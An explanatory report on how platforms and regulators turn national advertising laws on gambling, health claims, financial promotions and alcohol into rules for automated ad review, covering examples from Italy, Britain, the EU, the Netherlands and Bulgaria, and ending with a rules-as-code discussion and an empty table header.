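# Turning national advertising laws into rules that machines can enforce

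## How an advertising law becomes a decision about an ad

Most countries restrict what advertisers may say about food, medicines and investments, and many restrict or forbid ads for alcohol, gambling and political causes. These restrictions differ by country. Platforms such as Google and Meta sell advertising space across most of the world and check ads mostly with software, usually within a day. Someone must therefore turn each country's law into instructions that software can apply, and the people who work on this disagree about how to do it and how much of it is possible.

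Suppose an online casino with a British licence pays a platform to show an ad to users in Manchester and Milan on the same day in December 2026. The ad says "Spend £5 on casino products and get 20 free spins" (a free spin is a turn on a slot machine without a stake). The ad may run in Manchester. *Socially responsible incentives* (Rajania, 2025), a guide for operators from Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, lists this offer as compliant. The ad may not run in Milan, because Italy has forbidden almost all gambling advertising since 2018. The British decision depends on who the advertiser is and how the offer works, whereas knowing that the ad promotes gambling for money is enough to reach the Italian one.

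### From statute to enforcement rule

Google's *About the ad review process* says that Google checks ads against its own policies. Several texts lie between those policies and the statute. A regulator issues guidance on how it reads the statute, or sets conditions for the firms it licenses. In many countries the advertising industry also keeps a self-regulatory code. The platform then publishes an ad policy, which sets out which ads it accepts and on what conditions. The final text is the enforcement rule, the instruction that the review system applies to an ad. Engineers may write it as code, as a threshold for a classifier (a program trained to sort items into classes) or as a prompt to a language model. Different people write each of these texts for different purposes, and the content changes between the statute and the enforcement rule.

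Italy's gambling advertising law is short and broad. Article 9 of the 2018 "Dignity Decree", which AGCOM's *Delibera n. 132/19/CONS* (2019) reproduces in full, forbids advertising in any medium for games and betting with cash winnings. It exempts national lotteries with a deferred draw, local prize draws, and the safe-gambling logos of ADM, the customs and monopolies agency that licenses gambling.

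AGCOM, the communications regulator, then had to decide what counts as advertising. Its *Linee guida sulle modalità attuative dell'art. 9 del decreto-legge 12 luglio 2018* (2019) excludes mere information from the ban. A licensed operator may state odds, minimum stakes and any bonuses on its gambling site, provided that it does so with restraint and without promotional emphasis. The line about 20 free spins could therefore be lawful on the casino's own page, if soberly presented, and unlawful as a paid ad. The guidance clarifies where such information may appear, but it makes the law less precise about tone. AGCOM treats its examples as illustrations only and reserves the right to examine each message, including its language, graphics, sound and context.

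Seven years later, it was still unclear where information ends and promotion begins. SBC News' *Italian gambling regulator stands by bonus and content rules* (2026) reports that AGCOM acknowledged this lack of clarity and opened a review in May 2026. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 200/26/CONS* (2026) summarises a consultation on responsible-gambling campaigns in which the broadcaster RTI asked the regulator to delete a phrase about elements that "may attract minors", because a media owner could not tell with certainty whether a given message complied. RTI also wanted "effect" of encouraging gambling changed to "expression", so that the test would concern the content of a message and not its hypothetical consequences for viewers. "May attract minors" is an open-textured term, which takes judgement to apply to a new case, and RTI was asking for something closer to an enforcement rule.

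Britain has more layers of rules and relies on them more. Section 330 of the *Gambling Act 2005* makes it an offence to advertise unlawful gambling, which in practice mostly means gambling without the necessary licence. The rules about bonuses come from the Gambling Commission's conditions for licensees. Since 19 January 2026, an operator may not mix betting, casino, bingo and lottery products within one incentive. The same reform limits the wagering requirement, which is the number of times a customer must stake a bonus before withdrawing winnings, to ten (Duncalf, 2026, *Reminder*, written for the law firm Harris Hagan).

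The Gambling Commission's *5 - Marketing* requires licensees to obey the advertising codes of the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), and they can lose their licence for a breach. This gives legal force to the industry's own code, which is also the most open to interpretation of these texts. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which applies the CAP Code, publishes a rule that advertisers must follow the spirit as well as the letter of the gambling section. Another rule forbids gambling ads with strong appeal to under-18s. For that rule, the ASA gives advertisers some features to look for, such as cartoon animals, fairy tales and colourful, exaggerated graphics. A machine can at least search for these features, although they are signs of a violation rather than its definition.

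The ad policy, the next layer, omits parts of the law and adds new restrictions. When the Italian ban took effect, Google (2018) announced that only state lotteries with deferred drawing could run gambling ads in Italy. Google kept only this one of the statute's three exemptions and did not mention organisers of lawful local prize draws. Google's *Updates to Gambling and Games Policy (June 2024)* (2024) also prohibited Italian ads for social casino games, which imitate casino games without paying out money. AGCOM's definition of gambling expressly excludes games played purely for amusement, so this prohibition goes further than the regulator's guidelines. Google gave no reason in the notice. Both changes make the policy easier to apply, because a reviewer does not have to check whether a draw is local or a game pays out.

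For the UK, Google's *Update to Gambling and Games Policy (September 2024)* (2024) requires advertisers to be registered with the Gambling Commission, have a valid licence number and be certified by Google. It also excludes Northern Ireland, except for state-owned or government-licensed lotteries, so a user in Belfast, like one in Milan, should not see the casino ad. The UK entry has no test for how a bonus is designed or whether the ad's pictures appeal to children. Those matters fall under the advertiser's general duty to obey local law.

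Platforms do not publish their enforcement rules in full, but the British ban on mixed offers shows what writing one involves. Rajania gives ten sample offers with verdicts. "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins" fails because the customer places a bet and earns a casino reward, while the ad from Manchester passes because stake and reward both belong to the casino. A short rule reproduces all ten verdicts. It rejects an offer if the operator has picked rewards from two or more gambling products, or if it has picked one and the gambling needed to earn the reward is not confined to that product. The rule is nearly code, but to apply it the system must classify a spin as a casino product. It must also check whether the customer may spend bonus money on every product category, because bonus money is exempt only under that condition, which the operator may state on another page. Rajania presents the ten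 cases only as guidance, and the Commission does not approve offers in advance, so nobody will certify the rule as correct.

### What the platform leaves to the advertiser

Google openly leaves much of the legal checking to advertisers. On its help page about local law, it says it expects them to research the regulations in every location their ads target. The page lists national advertising codes for 27 countries, but not for the United States, Brazil or Japan. For Italy, it links to the industry's self-regulatory code rather than the 2018 decree or AGCOM's guidelines, so advertisers can't rely on it as a summary of Italian law.

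Google's *Legal requirements*, a related policy page, states that it does not explain local law exhaustively and that the advertiser remains responsible. The page used to contain examples, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Remove Examples From Legal Requirements Policies* (2023) reported that Google would remove them in August 2023 without changing anyone's duties.

Meta takes much the same position. Its *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* requires advertisers to comply with local laws and, where applicable, self-regulatory codes. It also says Meta may remove ads that governments, courts, non-governmental organisations or members of the public report as violating local law. Enforcement of rules that are not in the ad policy is therefore likely to begin with a complaint. In Europe, how far a platform can safely wait for complaints depends on the hosting exemption, the EU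 rule that a service storing users' content is not liable for it until it knows the content is illegal.

### The stages of ad review

Review starts automatically when an advertiser submits or edits an ad. Google completes most reviews within one business day, and Meta typically within 24 hours. Neither company publishes the exact order of its checks, but a system has to identify what an ad promotes and where it will run before it can choose the right rule.

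Category detection establishes what the ad is for. The result depends on the platform's definitions as much as on the ad. Meta defines online gambling as any product where something of monetary value forms part of both the entry and the prize. The casino bonus fits this definition. A social casino game without prizes of value does not, although Google refuses ads for such games in Italy. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, in which a model is trained to identify the risk scenario of a video ad, name the type of violation, match it to a rule and only then decide. If the model gets the scenario wrong, it may well apply the wrong rule.

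The next step is to check which countries the ad targets. Meta includes the advertiser's targeting settings in its review. If the casino ad targets "United Kingdom and Italy", Google's policies allow it in Great Britain but forbid it in Northern Ireland and Italy. A system that gives one verdict per ad must either block the ad where it is lawful or allow it where it is forbidden.

Google then checks the ad's headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination (the page the ad leads to). Different parts of British law apply to different parts of this material. The wording reveals a mixed offer, and the pictures may appeal to children. The destination matters because, when an online ad has too little space for the full significant conditions, the Gambling Commission lets the operator put them one click away, as long as the ad itself indicates that conditions apply.

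Video makes it easy to lose such details. To build training examples, Yang and colleagues sampled sixteen frames from each ad, kept three, and added a transcript of the speech. They left out machine-read on-screen text because overlays made it too noisy. Small print that appeared only in the thirteen discarded frames would not reach the model.

According to Google's *How automation is used in content moderation*, the company's AI either removes a violating ad or, where the decision needs more nuance, flags it for trained operators and analysts. Google then uses their decisions to train its models. If reviewers misread a policy early on, the models can learn that misreading as a rule, even though no one wrote it down. Google also considers an account's past violations, so it may treat identical ads from two advertisers differently.

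An advertiser whose ad is rejected can edit it, which restarts the review, or contest the decision. Meta lets advertisers request another review of rejected ads and restricted accounts.

Approval is provisional too. Meta may re-review an ad at any time, including while it is running, and has good reason to, because a change in the law can make an unchanged ad non-compliant. For example, "Bet £5 to get 20 free spins" began to break the rule on mixed products on 19 January 2026. Regulators also check live ads. The ASA's monitoring system processed more than 60 million ads in 2025, using AI models to flag possible breaches for staff, who decide whether to act.

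### Two kinds of error

A review system can fail in two ways. A wrongful block is a lawful ad that the system rejects (a false positive), and a missed violation is an unlawful ad that it lets through (a false negative). Two measures describe how often this happens. Precision is the share of flagged ads that really are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the system flags. Take 1,000 imaginary casino ads aimed at Great Britain, 100 of them unlawful:

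| | System flags the ad | System passes the ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful ads | 80 | 20 (missed violations) | 100 |
| Lawful ads | 40 (wrongful blocks) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision here is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. A cruder system that blocked every casino ad would raise recall to 100%, but its precision would fall to 10%. If the same 1,000 ads were aimed at Italy, where practically all of them are unlawful, the cruder system would score close to 100% on both measures. A system's error rate in one country is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in another.

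Both measures also assume that someone knows the right answer. Yang and colleagues labelled their test ads according to platform policies, which suits a company's own review. But a system could match every label and still be wrong about national law wherever policy and law differ. When Google rejects a social casino ad that Italian law allows, the decision is correct under Google's policy but is a wrongful block when measured against Italian law.

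### Four views on enforcement by machine

Researchers in computational law and governments that have tried "rules as code" want to write legal provisions as formal rules that a computer can execute. Developers of language models, including OpenAI, would instead give a model the written policy as instructions and let it judge each ad, an approach called policy-as-prompt. For gambling, Google and Meta already rely heavily on checking the advertiser instead of the ad, through licence numbers, certification or prior written permission. Both companies stopped accepting political ads in the EU in 2025, acting on the view that a platform should withdraw from a category when the rules are too hard to apply.

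## What the law asks about health, finance, alcohol and gambling ads

How well each of these approaches works depends on what a law requires a reviewer to find out. To apply Italy's gambling ban, a reviewer needs to know little more than what the ad promotes. Other laws require information that a reviewer can't get from the ad alone, such as a drink's vitamin content, an entry in a financial register, the age of the people who see the ad, or a clinical trial in the advertiser's files.

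### Health claims: a list in Europe, evidence in the United States

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) forbids every health claim in food advertising unless the claim is on an EU list of authorised claims and meets the conditions for its use. A list like this, which permits only what it contains, is called a positive list. The regulation defines a health claim as any message that states, suggests or implies a link between a food and health, such as "Vitamin C boosts your immune system" in an ad for an orange drink. Pictures and symbols count, so an advertiser can't escape the rule by replacing that sentence with a drawing of a shield.

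The list has an entry similar to the ad's line. According to FAIA's *immune system*, a web page from a food ingredients trade association, the EU has authorised the wording "contributes to the normal function of the immune system" for vitamin C and several other vitamins and minerals. A reviewer has to compare both the ad's wording and the drink's composition with this entry.

The wording fails because "boosts" describes an immune system that works better than it otherwise would, and the EU has not authorised that claim. "Contributes to the normal function" is weaker, and describes an immune system that works as it should when a person gets enough of the vitamin. But a rule that demanded an exact text match would be too strict, because advertisers may reword an authorised claim if consumers would take it to mean the same thing. National authorities have agreed on principles for such rewording,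 under which the new version must not be stronger than the original. "Helps your immune system to work normally" should therefore pass, but even this lookup requires a fairly small judgement about meaning.

Even if the advertiser corrects the wording, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), which contains the list, allows vitamin claims of this kind only for a food that is at least a "source of" the vitamin. Under EU labelling law, a drink generally qualifies if 100 ml provides 7.5% of the daily reference value. For vitamin C that value is 80 mg, so the threshold is 6 mg per 100 ml. A single-portion package also qualifies if the portion provides 15% of the reference value, or 12 mg.

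If the orange drink contains 5 mg per 100 ml, a one-litre carton fails. A 250 ml bottle of the same drink contains 12.5 mg and passes as a single portion. The two ads could differ only in the picture of the package, and neither has to mention a quantity, so a review system would have to get the recipe and the pack size from the advertiser or the product page.

A health claim must also name the ingredient it is authorised for. FoodNavigator's *EU immunity health claims* (2012) reported that Danone had reformulated its drinking yoghurt Actimel in several EU countries. The EU had authorised no health claims for probiotics, the live bacteria such drinks were known for. Danone kept its bacterial culture but heavily marketed the product's vitamins D and B6, for which the immunity wording is allowed. An ad could be lawful if it credited the vitamins with the effect on immunity, but not if it credited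 the bacteria.

Pictures can change which entry applies. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, assessed vitamin C's effect on immune function during and after extreme physical exercise as a separate claim. The authorised claim requires 200 mg a day on top of the recommended intake. If the orange drink's ad shows an exhausted marathon runner beside the ordinary immunity wording, the reviewer has to decide whether the picture implies the exercise claim, for which the drink contains far too little vitamin C.

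#### Claims about plants

The list is unfinished for botanical substances. Food Compliance International's *The CJEU clarifies use of health claims on botanicals* (2025) reports that the Commission suspended its evaluation of these claims in 2010, mainly for lack of human studies. This left more than 2,000 applications pending, and in 2012 the Commission put the claims on an "on-hold" list. Businesses and national courts then had to work out whether an unexamined claim was forbidden or tolerated.

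In April 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on health claims for botanical substances in case C-386/23. Novel Nutriology, a German company, had advertised a food supplement by claiming that its saffron and melon juice extracts improved mood or reduced feelings of stress and fatigue. A German trade association sued to stop the claims. According to the court's press release, *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025), advertisers may not use such claims until the European Commission has examined and listed them, unless a transitional rule already permits them. Parziale (2025), in a commentary on the case, stresses that the prohibition holds however long the Commission takes.

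The exception makes automated enforcement harder. Under the transitional rules, an advertiser may keep making a claim about a bodily function, such as digestion, while the evaluation is pending, on its own responsibility and within national law. Claims about psychological functions, such as mood, face stricter conditions. If no member state had evaluated and authorised such a claim, someone had to apply for authorisation before 19 January 2008, and Novel Nutriology had not done so. To check an ad for a herbal supplement, a platform would therefore have to classify the claim, look for it among the pending ones and possibly trace an application from almost nineteen years ago. Blocking all botanical health claims would be much easier, but it would wrongly block claims that a transitional rule still allows.

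#### The American test

The United States has no comparable positive list for advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive ads, requires an advertiser to have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for a health claim before making it. The FTC defines this as research that qualified experts have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their field accepts as reliable. Its 2022 guidance on health products says such evidence will generally mean randomised controlled trials on humans.

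Whether an ad may say "boosts your immune system" depends on the claim's meaning and the evidence for it. A reviewer must first work out what consumers would take the phrase to promise, then check whether the advertiser's studies tested for that effect, with a similar dose and on similar people. Under US law, a claim to treat or prevent a disease can also turn a food supplement into an unapproved drug.

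Having studies is not enough to justify a health claim. POM Wonderful, a maker of pomegranate juice, had spent more than $35 million on research, but the FTC still found that its ads made misleading claims about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. A federal appeals court upheld that finding in 2015. The court also allowed the FTC to require at least one randomised controlled trial for any future disease claim by the company, but rejected its demand for two.

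Advertisers don't have to publish this evidence, so a platform may never see it. With the EU list and a product specification, a reviewer can settle most vitamin claims in minutes. The American rule gives advertisers more freedom to make new claims, but a reviewer needs the scientific evidence and enough expertise to judge it.

### Financial promotions: who communicates, and with what warning

British financial law first restricts who may communicate or approve an ad. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 covers financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements, communicated in the course of business, to engage in investment activity. It forbids them unless an authorised person communicates them or has approved their content. Authorised persons are mostly firms with permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator.

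A company without authorisation cannot lawfully advertise "Earn 9% a year with our property bonds" unless an authorised firm has approved the ad. Since February 2024, that firm has generally also needed specific FCA permission to approve other companies' promotions. The FCA's public register shows whether the advertiser is authorised and which firms may approve promotions for others, but not whether one of them approved this particular ad. The reviewer therefore needs a record of the approval from the advertiser or the approving firm. If the advertiser later changes 9% to 11%, the old approval no longer covers the ad.

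A separate order contains exemptions, including some for promotions to investment professionals and certified high-net-worth individuals. These depend on who receives the ad. A platform may infer from users' behaviour that they are wealthy and target ads accordingly, but the high-net-worth exemption depends on a statement signed by the investor.

Cryptoassets came under section 21 on 8 October 2023. Authorised firms may communicate their own crypto promotions, and so may crypto businesses registered with the FCA under anti-money-laundering rules. The FCA also prescribed a warning for these ads, which begins "Don't invest unless you're prepared to lose all the money you invest" and adds that the investment is high-risk and that consumers should not expect protection if something goes wrong. Ads can carry a shorter version on channels where character limits leave no room for the full text.

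Software can search for a fixed warning sentence more easily than it can assess almost anything else in an ad. But the warning must also be prominent, and a text match can't show whether pale letters at the bottom of a busy video are prominent enough. The FCA also bans incentives such as bonuses for new customers and for referring a friend, so "Join today and get £20 in bitcoin" fails even with a perfect warning beneath it. The ad as a whole must be fair, clear and not misleading, a standard that leaves room for interpretation.

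In the EU, by contrast, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires ads for public offers of most kinds of token to declare that no authority in any member state has reviewed or approved the ad, and that the offeror alone is responsible for its content. MiCA also bars national authorities from requiring prior approval of these ads. A reviewer in the EU therefore checks for the declaration, whereas a British reviewer may have to check that the ad was approved.

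The MiCA statement applies to offers of tokens and their admission to trading. An exchange that advertises its own service with "Buy bitcoin with us" must be authorised as a crypto-asset service provider, and its marketing must be fair, clear and not misleading, but it does not need the statement. A rule that required the statement in every crypto ad would wrongly block the exchange's ad. For a token offer, MiCA also requires the ad to be consistent with the white paper (the disclosure document that the offeror publishes), so the reviewer must compare the two.

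Some warnings contain a number that only the advertiser can supply. In both the UK and the EU, firms that sell contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price movements, must state what percentage of their own retail customers' accounts lose money. A machine can confirm that the percentage is there, but it needs the firm's account data to check whether the figure is correct.

### Alcohol: permitted facts, forbidden brands and judgements of tone

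France's Loi Evin of 1991, now part of the public health code, contains two lists of what it permits. One names the media in which alcohol ads may run, including most of the press, posters, radio at certain hours and, since 2009, online services. Television and cinema are not on the list, so alcohol ads may not run there. Radio stations may broadcast them from midnight until 5 pm on most days. On Wednesdays, when children traditionally have little or no school, they must stop at 7 am. Online, the law excludes services aimed mainly at young people and those run by sports bodies, and it forbids ads that are intrusive or interstitial (shown between two pages).

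The other list covers content. An ad may give the drink's strength, origin, composition, producer, method of production, terms of sale and way of serving, and may refer objectively to its colour, smell and taste. It must also state that alcohol abuse is dangerous to health. "Merlot from Bordeaux, 13%, aged in oak" fits the list, but a scene of friends dancing on a beach does not.

French courts have still had to interpret the list. The Bordeaux wine council ran posters of smiling wine professionals holding a glass, and an anti-addiction association argued that these went beyond the permitted information. In 2015 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, let a judgment in the wine council's favour stand. A system that rejected every ad showing a smiling face next to a wine glass would have wrongly rejected those posters.

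Norway goes further and bans advertising of drinks above 2.5% alcohol, with narrow exceptions, such as for the trade press. The ban also covers other products that carry the same brand or distinguishing mark, so a reviewer has to identify the advertised product and then check what else its maker sells under that name.

The UK allows alcohol advertising by default, but section 18 of the CAP Code restricts its content and placement. Advertisers may not use a medium if more than 25% of its audience is under 18. Nobody who drinks or plays a significant role in an ad may be, or seem to be, under 25. Ads may not link alcohol to social or sexual success, encourage excessive drinking or appeal particularly to under-18s. The Code also bans health claims, as does EU law for any drink above 1.2% alcohol, so the orange drink's authorised vitamin C wording would become unlawful if the manufacturer turned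 the product into an alcoholic cocktail.

Norway, France and the UK treat an ad for the alcohol-free version of a famous lager differently. Norway bans it because the product shares its brand with the ordinary beer. French law treats an ad for a non-alcoholic product as indirect alcohol advertising if its name or appearance recalls an alcoholic drink, with an exception for some older brands. The lager ad will therefore normally have to satisfy the Loi Evin. The UK allows the ad, but it must prominently state the product's alcohol content.

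Many advertisers miss that British duty. The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes a trial in which the regulator used a language model to check nearly 6,000 online ads against all of section 18. Experts then reviewed the ads that the model flagged. The ASA found potential problems in about 48% of the ads for alcohol-free products, almost entirely because the alcohol content was missing or unclear. It judged about 96% of the ads for alcoholic drinks very likely compliant.

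The trial also shows where section 18 is hard to apply. One ad described a drink as "Gentle on the Waistline", and both the model and the experts classed this as a probable breach because it implied a benefit for weight control. Another ad paired the phrase "The night of your life" with flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The experts agreed only that this ad raised concerns and would probably need further investigation. About 2% of the alcohol ads were borderline in this way. Reviewers have no more facts to look up for such ads and must judge the impression the whole ad gives.

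### Gambling: four different questions about the same offer

The casino ad offering 20 free spins may run in Manchester but not in Milan, and other rules would apply in Amsterdam and Sofia.

#### Italy: which communications fall outside the ban

Besides the statute's own exemptions, AGCOM's guidelines exclude several kinds of communication from the Italian ban. *AGCOM sets forth new guidelines defining the restrictions on gambling* (Apa and Foco, 2019) lists business-to-business communications, industry-only trade fairs, services that compare bookmakers' odds, and the unpaid ranking of operators by search engine and app store algorithms. An operator's name can therefore appear lawfully in an unpaid search result. The reviewer needs to know what the message contains, who its audience is, and whether the operator paid for the placement.

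Italy now requires online gambling licensees to spend 0.2% of their annual net revenue, up to €1 million, on responsible-gambling campaigns that refer to their brand, according to DLA Piper's *Italian responsible gambling advertising rules* (2026). AGCOM's draft rules of April 2026 would forbid calls to action, mentions of bonuses or odds, and links to gambling sites in these campaigns, and would allow the logo only as a small signature. A machine can check for links and bonuses, but it would have more trouble with the proposed ban on "emotional or aspirational messaging", since a campaign against addiction will often try to move its audience. A filter that blocked every Italian ad with a casino's logo would also block campaigns that the casino must run under its licence.

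#### The UK: appeal to children

Since October 2022, British rules have barred gambling ads that are likely to have "strong appeal" to under-18s. The previous wording, which still applies to alcohol ads, was "particular appeal", meaning that an ad was likely to appeal more to under-18s than to adults. Under the new test, an ad's appeal to adults is irrelevant. A Premier League footballer whom parents and children admire equally could appear in a gambling ad under the old test but will generally fail the new one.

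The ASA applied the new test in December 2022 to a Ladbrokes tweet that pictured the footballers Philippe Coutinho, Jesse Lingard and Kalidou Koulibaly. It ruled that well-known Premier League players were likely to appeal strongly to under-18s. The rule exempts places where an advertiser can exclude practically all under-18s, but the ASA did not accept that Twitter was one, because users there stated their own age. The same picture might be lawful in an email to customers whose age the company had checked. An automated system could only predict the ASA's judgement, and to do that it would have to recognise the person in the ad, estimate that person's following among children and take account of how the platform verifies age.

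The UK is likely to keep allowing gambling ads subject to conditions. Bjoerck (2026) reports in *UK rejects Lords’ call for gambling ad ban* that the British government rejected a comprehensive ban in November 2026. The government argued that a ban would not target the people most at risk and could make licensed operators harder to tell from illegal ones.

#### The Netherlands: the audience an ad reaches

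The Netherlands banned untargeted ads for online gambling on 1 July 2023, including all such ads on broadcast television and radio, in print and in public places. Licensed operators could still advertise online if they aimed their ads away from minors, young adults and other vulnerable groups and let people opt out. At least 95% of the people reached had to be 24 or older. Dutch rules had already barred celebrities and professional athletes from these ads, whatever their following among children, so a reviewer largely avoids having to judge whether someone appeals to children, as the British rules require.

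The 95% threshold is precise, but nobody can check it from the ad alone. Before a campaign starts, a platform can check the targeting settings and predict who will see the ad. It can measure the actual share only from delivery data, whose accuracy depends on the platform's information about its users' ages. A campaign that passes review may therefore prove unlawful a week later, even if its text, pictures and settings stay the same.

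#### Bulgaria: which channel carries the ad

The reach of an advertising ban can depend on how the law defines a medium, as in Bulgaria. In May 2024 the country banned gambling advertising on radio and television, in print and in electronic media, including websites. The law also defined gambling advertising broadly, to include any commercial message that uses an operator's name or trademark (Nikolova, 2024, *Ban on the advertising of gambling in radio and television programmes*). In theory, a reviewer could therefore identify these ads with little more than a list of brands.

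Two months later the National Revenue Agency, which regulates gambling, published its reading of the law. It concluded that Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok did not fall under the Radio and Television Act, so gambling ads there were in principle lawful (Ivanov, 2024, *The NRA clarifies new legislation on the ban of gambling advertising*). It reached the same conclusion about videos and podcasts on YouTube and Twitch. A platform relying on the statute alone might have blocked ads that the regulator considered lawful.

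Politicians then tried to close the gap. In October 2026, the government sent a draft for a complete ban to the European Commission (Dawson, 2026, *Bulgaria submits legislation to completely ban gambling advertising*). In November, three bills passed a first vote unanimously. Bozhidar Bozhanov, an opposition politician, called the 2024 ban "poorly drafted" (Goodman, 2026, *Bulgarian parliament moves to strengthen advertising ban*). The version that a parliamentary committee approved in early December covered social media, outdoor advertising and vehicles as well as the older media. It also banned bonuses and free bets but kept an exception for licensed affiliates (Evans, 2026, *Bulgaria’s gambling ad ban clears second reading as affiliates win reprieve*).

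Bulgaria's parliament passed the final law on 8 December, to take effect on 1 January 2027. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria’s Parliament passes law not quite (or at all) banning gambling advertising* (2026) reports that it bans gambling ads in streets and other urban spaces, as well as video ads. Each operator may advertise on one website and up to five social media channels, and there is a narrow exception for sports sponsorship. A member of the ruling party said the restrictions would cover 95% of all forms of gambling advertising. The opposition replied that the law's exception for affiliates would still allow most of it.

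Affiliates earn commission for bringing players to a gambling company. They have needed a licence since a change in the law for 2026, according to CMS's *Bulgaria introduces mandatory licensing for affiliate operators promoting gambling*. The National Revenue Agency issues the licence and can revoke it. Bozhanov predicted that media companies would register as affiliates on the day the new law takes effect. If they do, a reviewer who sees a casino ad from a Bulgarian news site will have to check the site's licence. If the ad comes from the casino itself, the reviewer will have to check whether the account is one of the casino's five permitted channels. The law was first planned as a complete ban, but it now depends heavily on registers.

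### Five kinds of test

The rules in these four sectors use five kinds of test. The most mechanical is a lookup in a list of permitted claims, media or facts. This includes near-total bans, where the reviewer identifies the product and then checks a short list of exceptions. The second test checks for a licence or approval, the third checks for a statement that the ad must carry, and the fourth checks who sees the ad and when. The fifth requires open-textured judgement.

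Most ads must meet more than one requirement. A crypto ad in Britain, for example, must come from someone legally entitled to send it, carry the prescribed warning and give a fair overall impression. The table therefore sorts individual requirements, so several laws appear more than once.

| Test | Requirements | What the reviewer needs besides the ad |
|---|---|---|
| List lookup | EU authorised health claims; French lists of media and content for alcohol; Norwegian alcohol ban; Italian gambling ban | The current list and its exceptions; for vitamin claims, also the recipe and pack size; for Norway, the maker's other products |
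| Licence status | UK authorisation or approval of financial promotions; EU authorisation of crypto exchanges; British and Dutch gambling licences; Bulgarian affiliate licences | A public register; for UK approvals, a record that covers this exact ad |
| Required statement | UK crypto warning; MiCA statement for token offers; French alcohol health message; alcohol content of alcohol-free drinks in the UK | The prescribed wording or the true figure, and a standard for prominence |
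| Audience or timing condition | UK 25% limit on under-18s for alcohol; Dutch 95% threshold for gambling; French radio hours for alcohol; UK exemption for certified wealthy investors | Targeting settings, delivery data, a broadcast schedule or proof of the recipient's status |
| Open-textured judgement | US scientific evidence for health claims; "fair, clear and not misleading"; "strong appeal" to under-18s; irresponsible drinking; promotional emphasis in Italian gambling information | Guidance and past rulings; for US health claims, the advertiser's studies |

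## The case for writing the law as formal rules

A list lookup, a licence check, a required sentence and an age threshold all resemble ordinary computer code. Supporters of "rules as code" want governments, or whoever has to apply a law, to write it as code. The idea dates to 1986, when Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026, *Confidently Wrong*).

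Governments took it up much later. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) dates the current practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme of 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since that year, and the French public finance administration has coded parts of the country's tax law. In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales translated its Community Gaming Regulation into code, and its consumer agency used that code to build a compliance tool.

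The main attraction of formal rules is that a program gives the same answer every time. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis builds software for executing legal rules, contrast this with language models, which they tested on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. The researchers then ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong. By April most of these errors had disappeared, but the model's name had not changed, so a firm that had tested it in March would have had no notice of the change.

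The company's engine matched the answer key in all 225 benchmark cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the key consists of the same formal rules the engine executes. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside collection of legal reasoning tasks. The engine was significantly more accurate on these cases than each of three leading models.

Supporters also value being able to trace a decision to a clause. In Catala, the programming language that the French administration uses, programmers can place each piece of code beside the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can check the two together. Programmers can also test the code before anyone relies on it. Some of the benefit doesn't require a computer. A report to Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly (2026), describes a project on logic and computing that led to new guidance and training for the people who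 draft the island's laws in English.

But a program that applies its rules consistently also repeats any mistake in them. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which compared official data to find people the state had supposedly overpaid. Legal errors in the code led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. On an advertising platform, one wrong rule could block every lawful ad of a certain kind at once.

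### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

LegalRuleML is a standard format for writing legal rules that different computer systems can read. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) summarises its definitions of three effects that a rule can have. An obligation is something a person must do, such as putting the risk warning in a British crypto ad, and a prohibition is something they must not do, such as advertising a casino in Italy. A permission means that no prohibition covers the action, or that the person has no duty to do the opposite. The French list of facts that a wine ad may mention is a set of permissions.

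LegalRuleML only records rules. To draw conclusions from them, a programmer has to convert them into a logic. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes earlier work that did this with defeasible logic, in which a general rule holds until a stronger rule defeats it. *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that forbids U-turns at traffic lights and another that permits them where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If both rules apply and neither is ranked as stronger, the program reaches no conclusion.

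The Italian gambling ban and one of its exemptions look like this in a notation similar to the one Witt and colleagues used, where `[F]` means forbidden, `[P]` means permitted and `>>` means "defeats":

```
ban:      gamblingForMoney     => [F] publishAd
lottery:  deferredDrawLottery  => [P] publishAd
lottery >> ban
```

Catala handles exceptions through default logic, which *Catala* (2021) writes as *a : b / c*. If *a* holds and *b* is consistent with the known facts, then *c* follows. For Italy, *a* is "the ad promotes gambling for money", *b* is "the game is not a deferred-draw lottery" and *c* is "the ad is forbidden". The programmer can write the general case and the exceptions in separate places, in the statute's order.

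A Catala program stops with an error if two exceptions contradict each other or the law does not cover a situation. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a method for testing such programs automatically. A platform could use this method to find contradictions in its rules before advertisers do.

### Six records and one ad

The table encodes some of the gambling rules of Italy, Great Britain and the Netherlands as records with the same fields. It is far from complete. For example, it omits Great Britain's cap on wagering requirements and the Dutch ban on celebrities and athletes in gambling ads.

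| Record | Country | Category | Condition | Exception | Effect | Start date | Source clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
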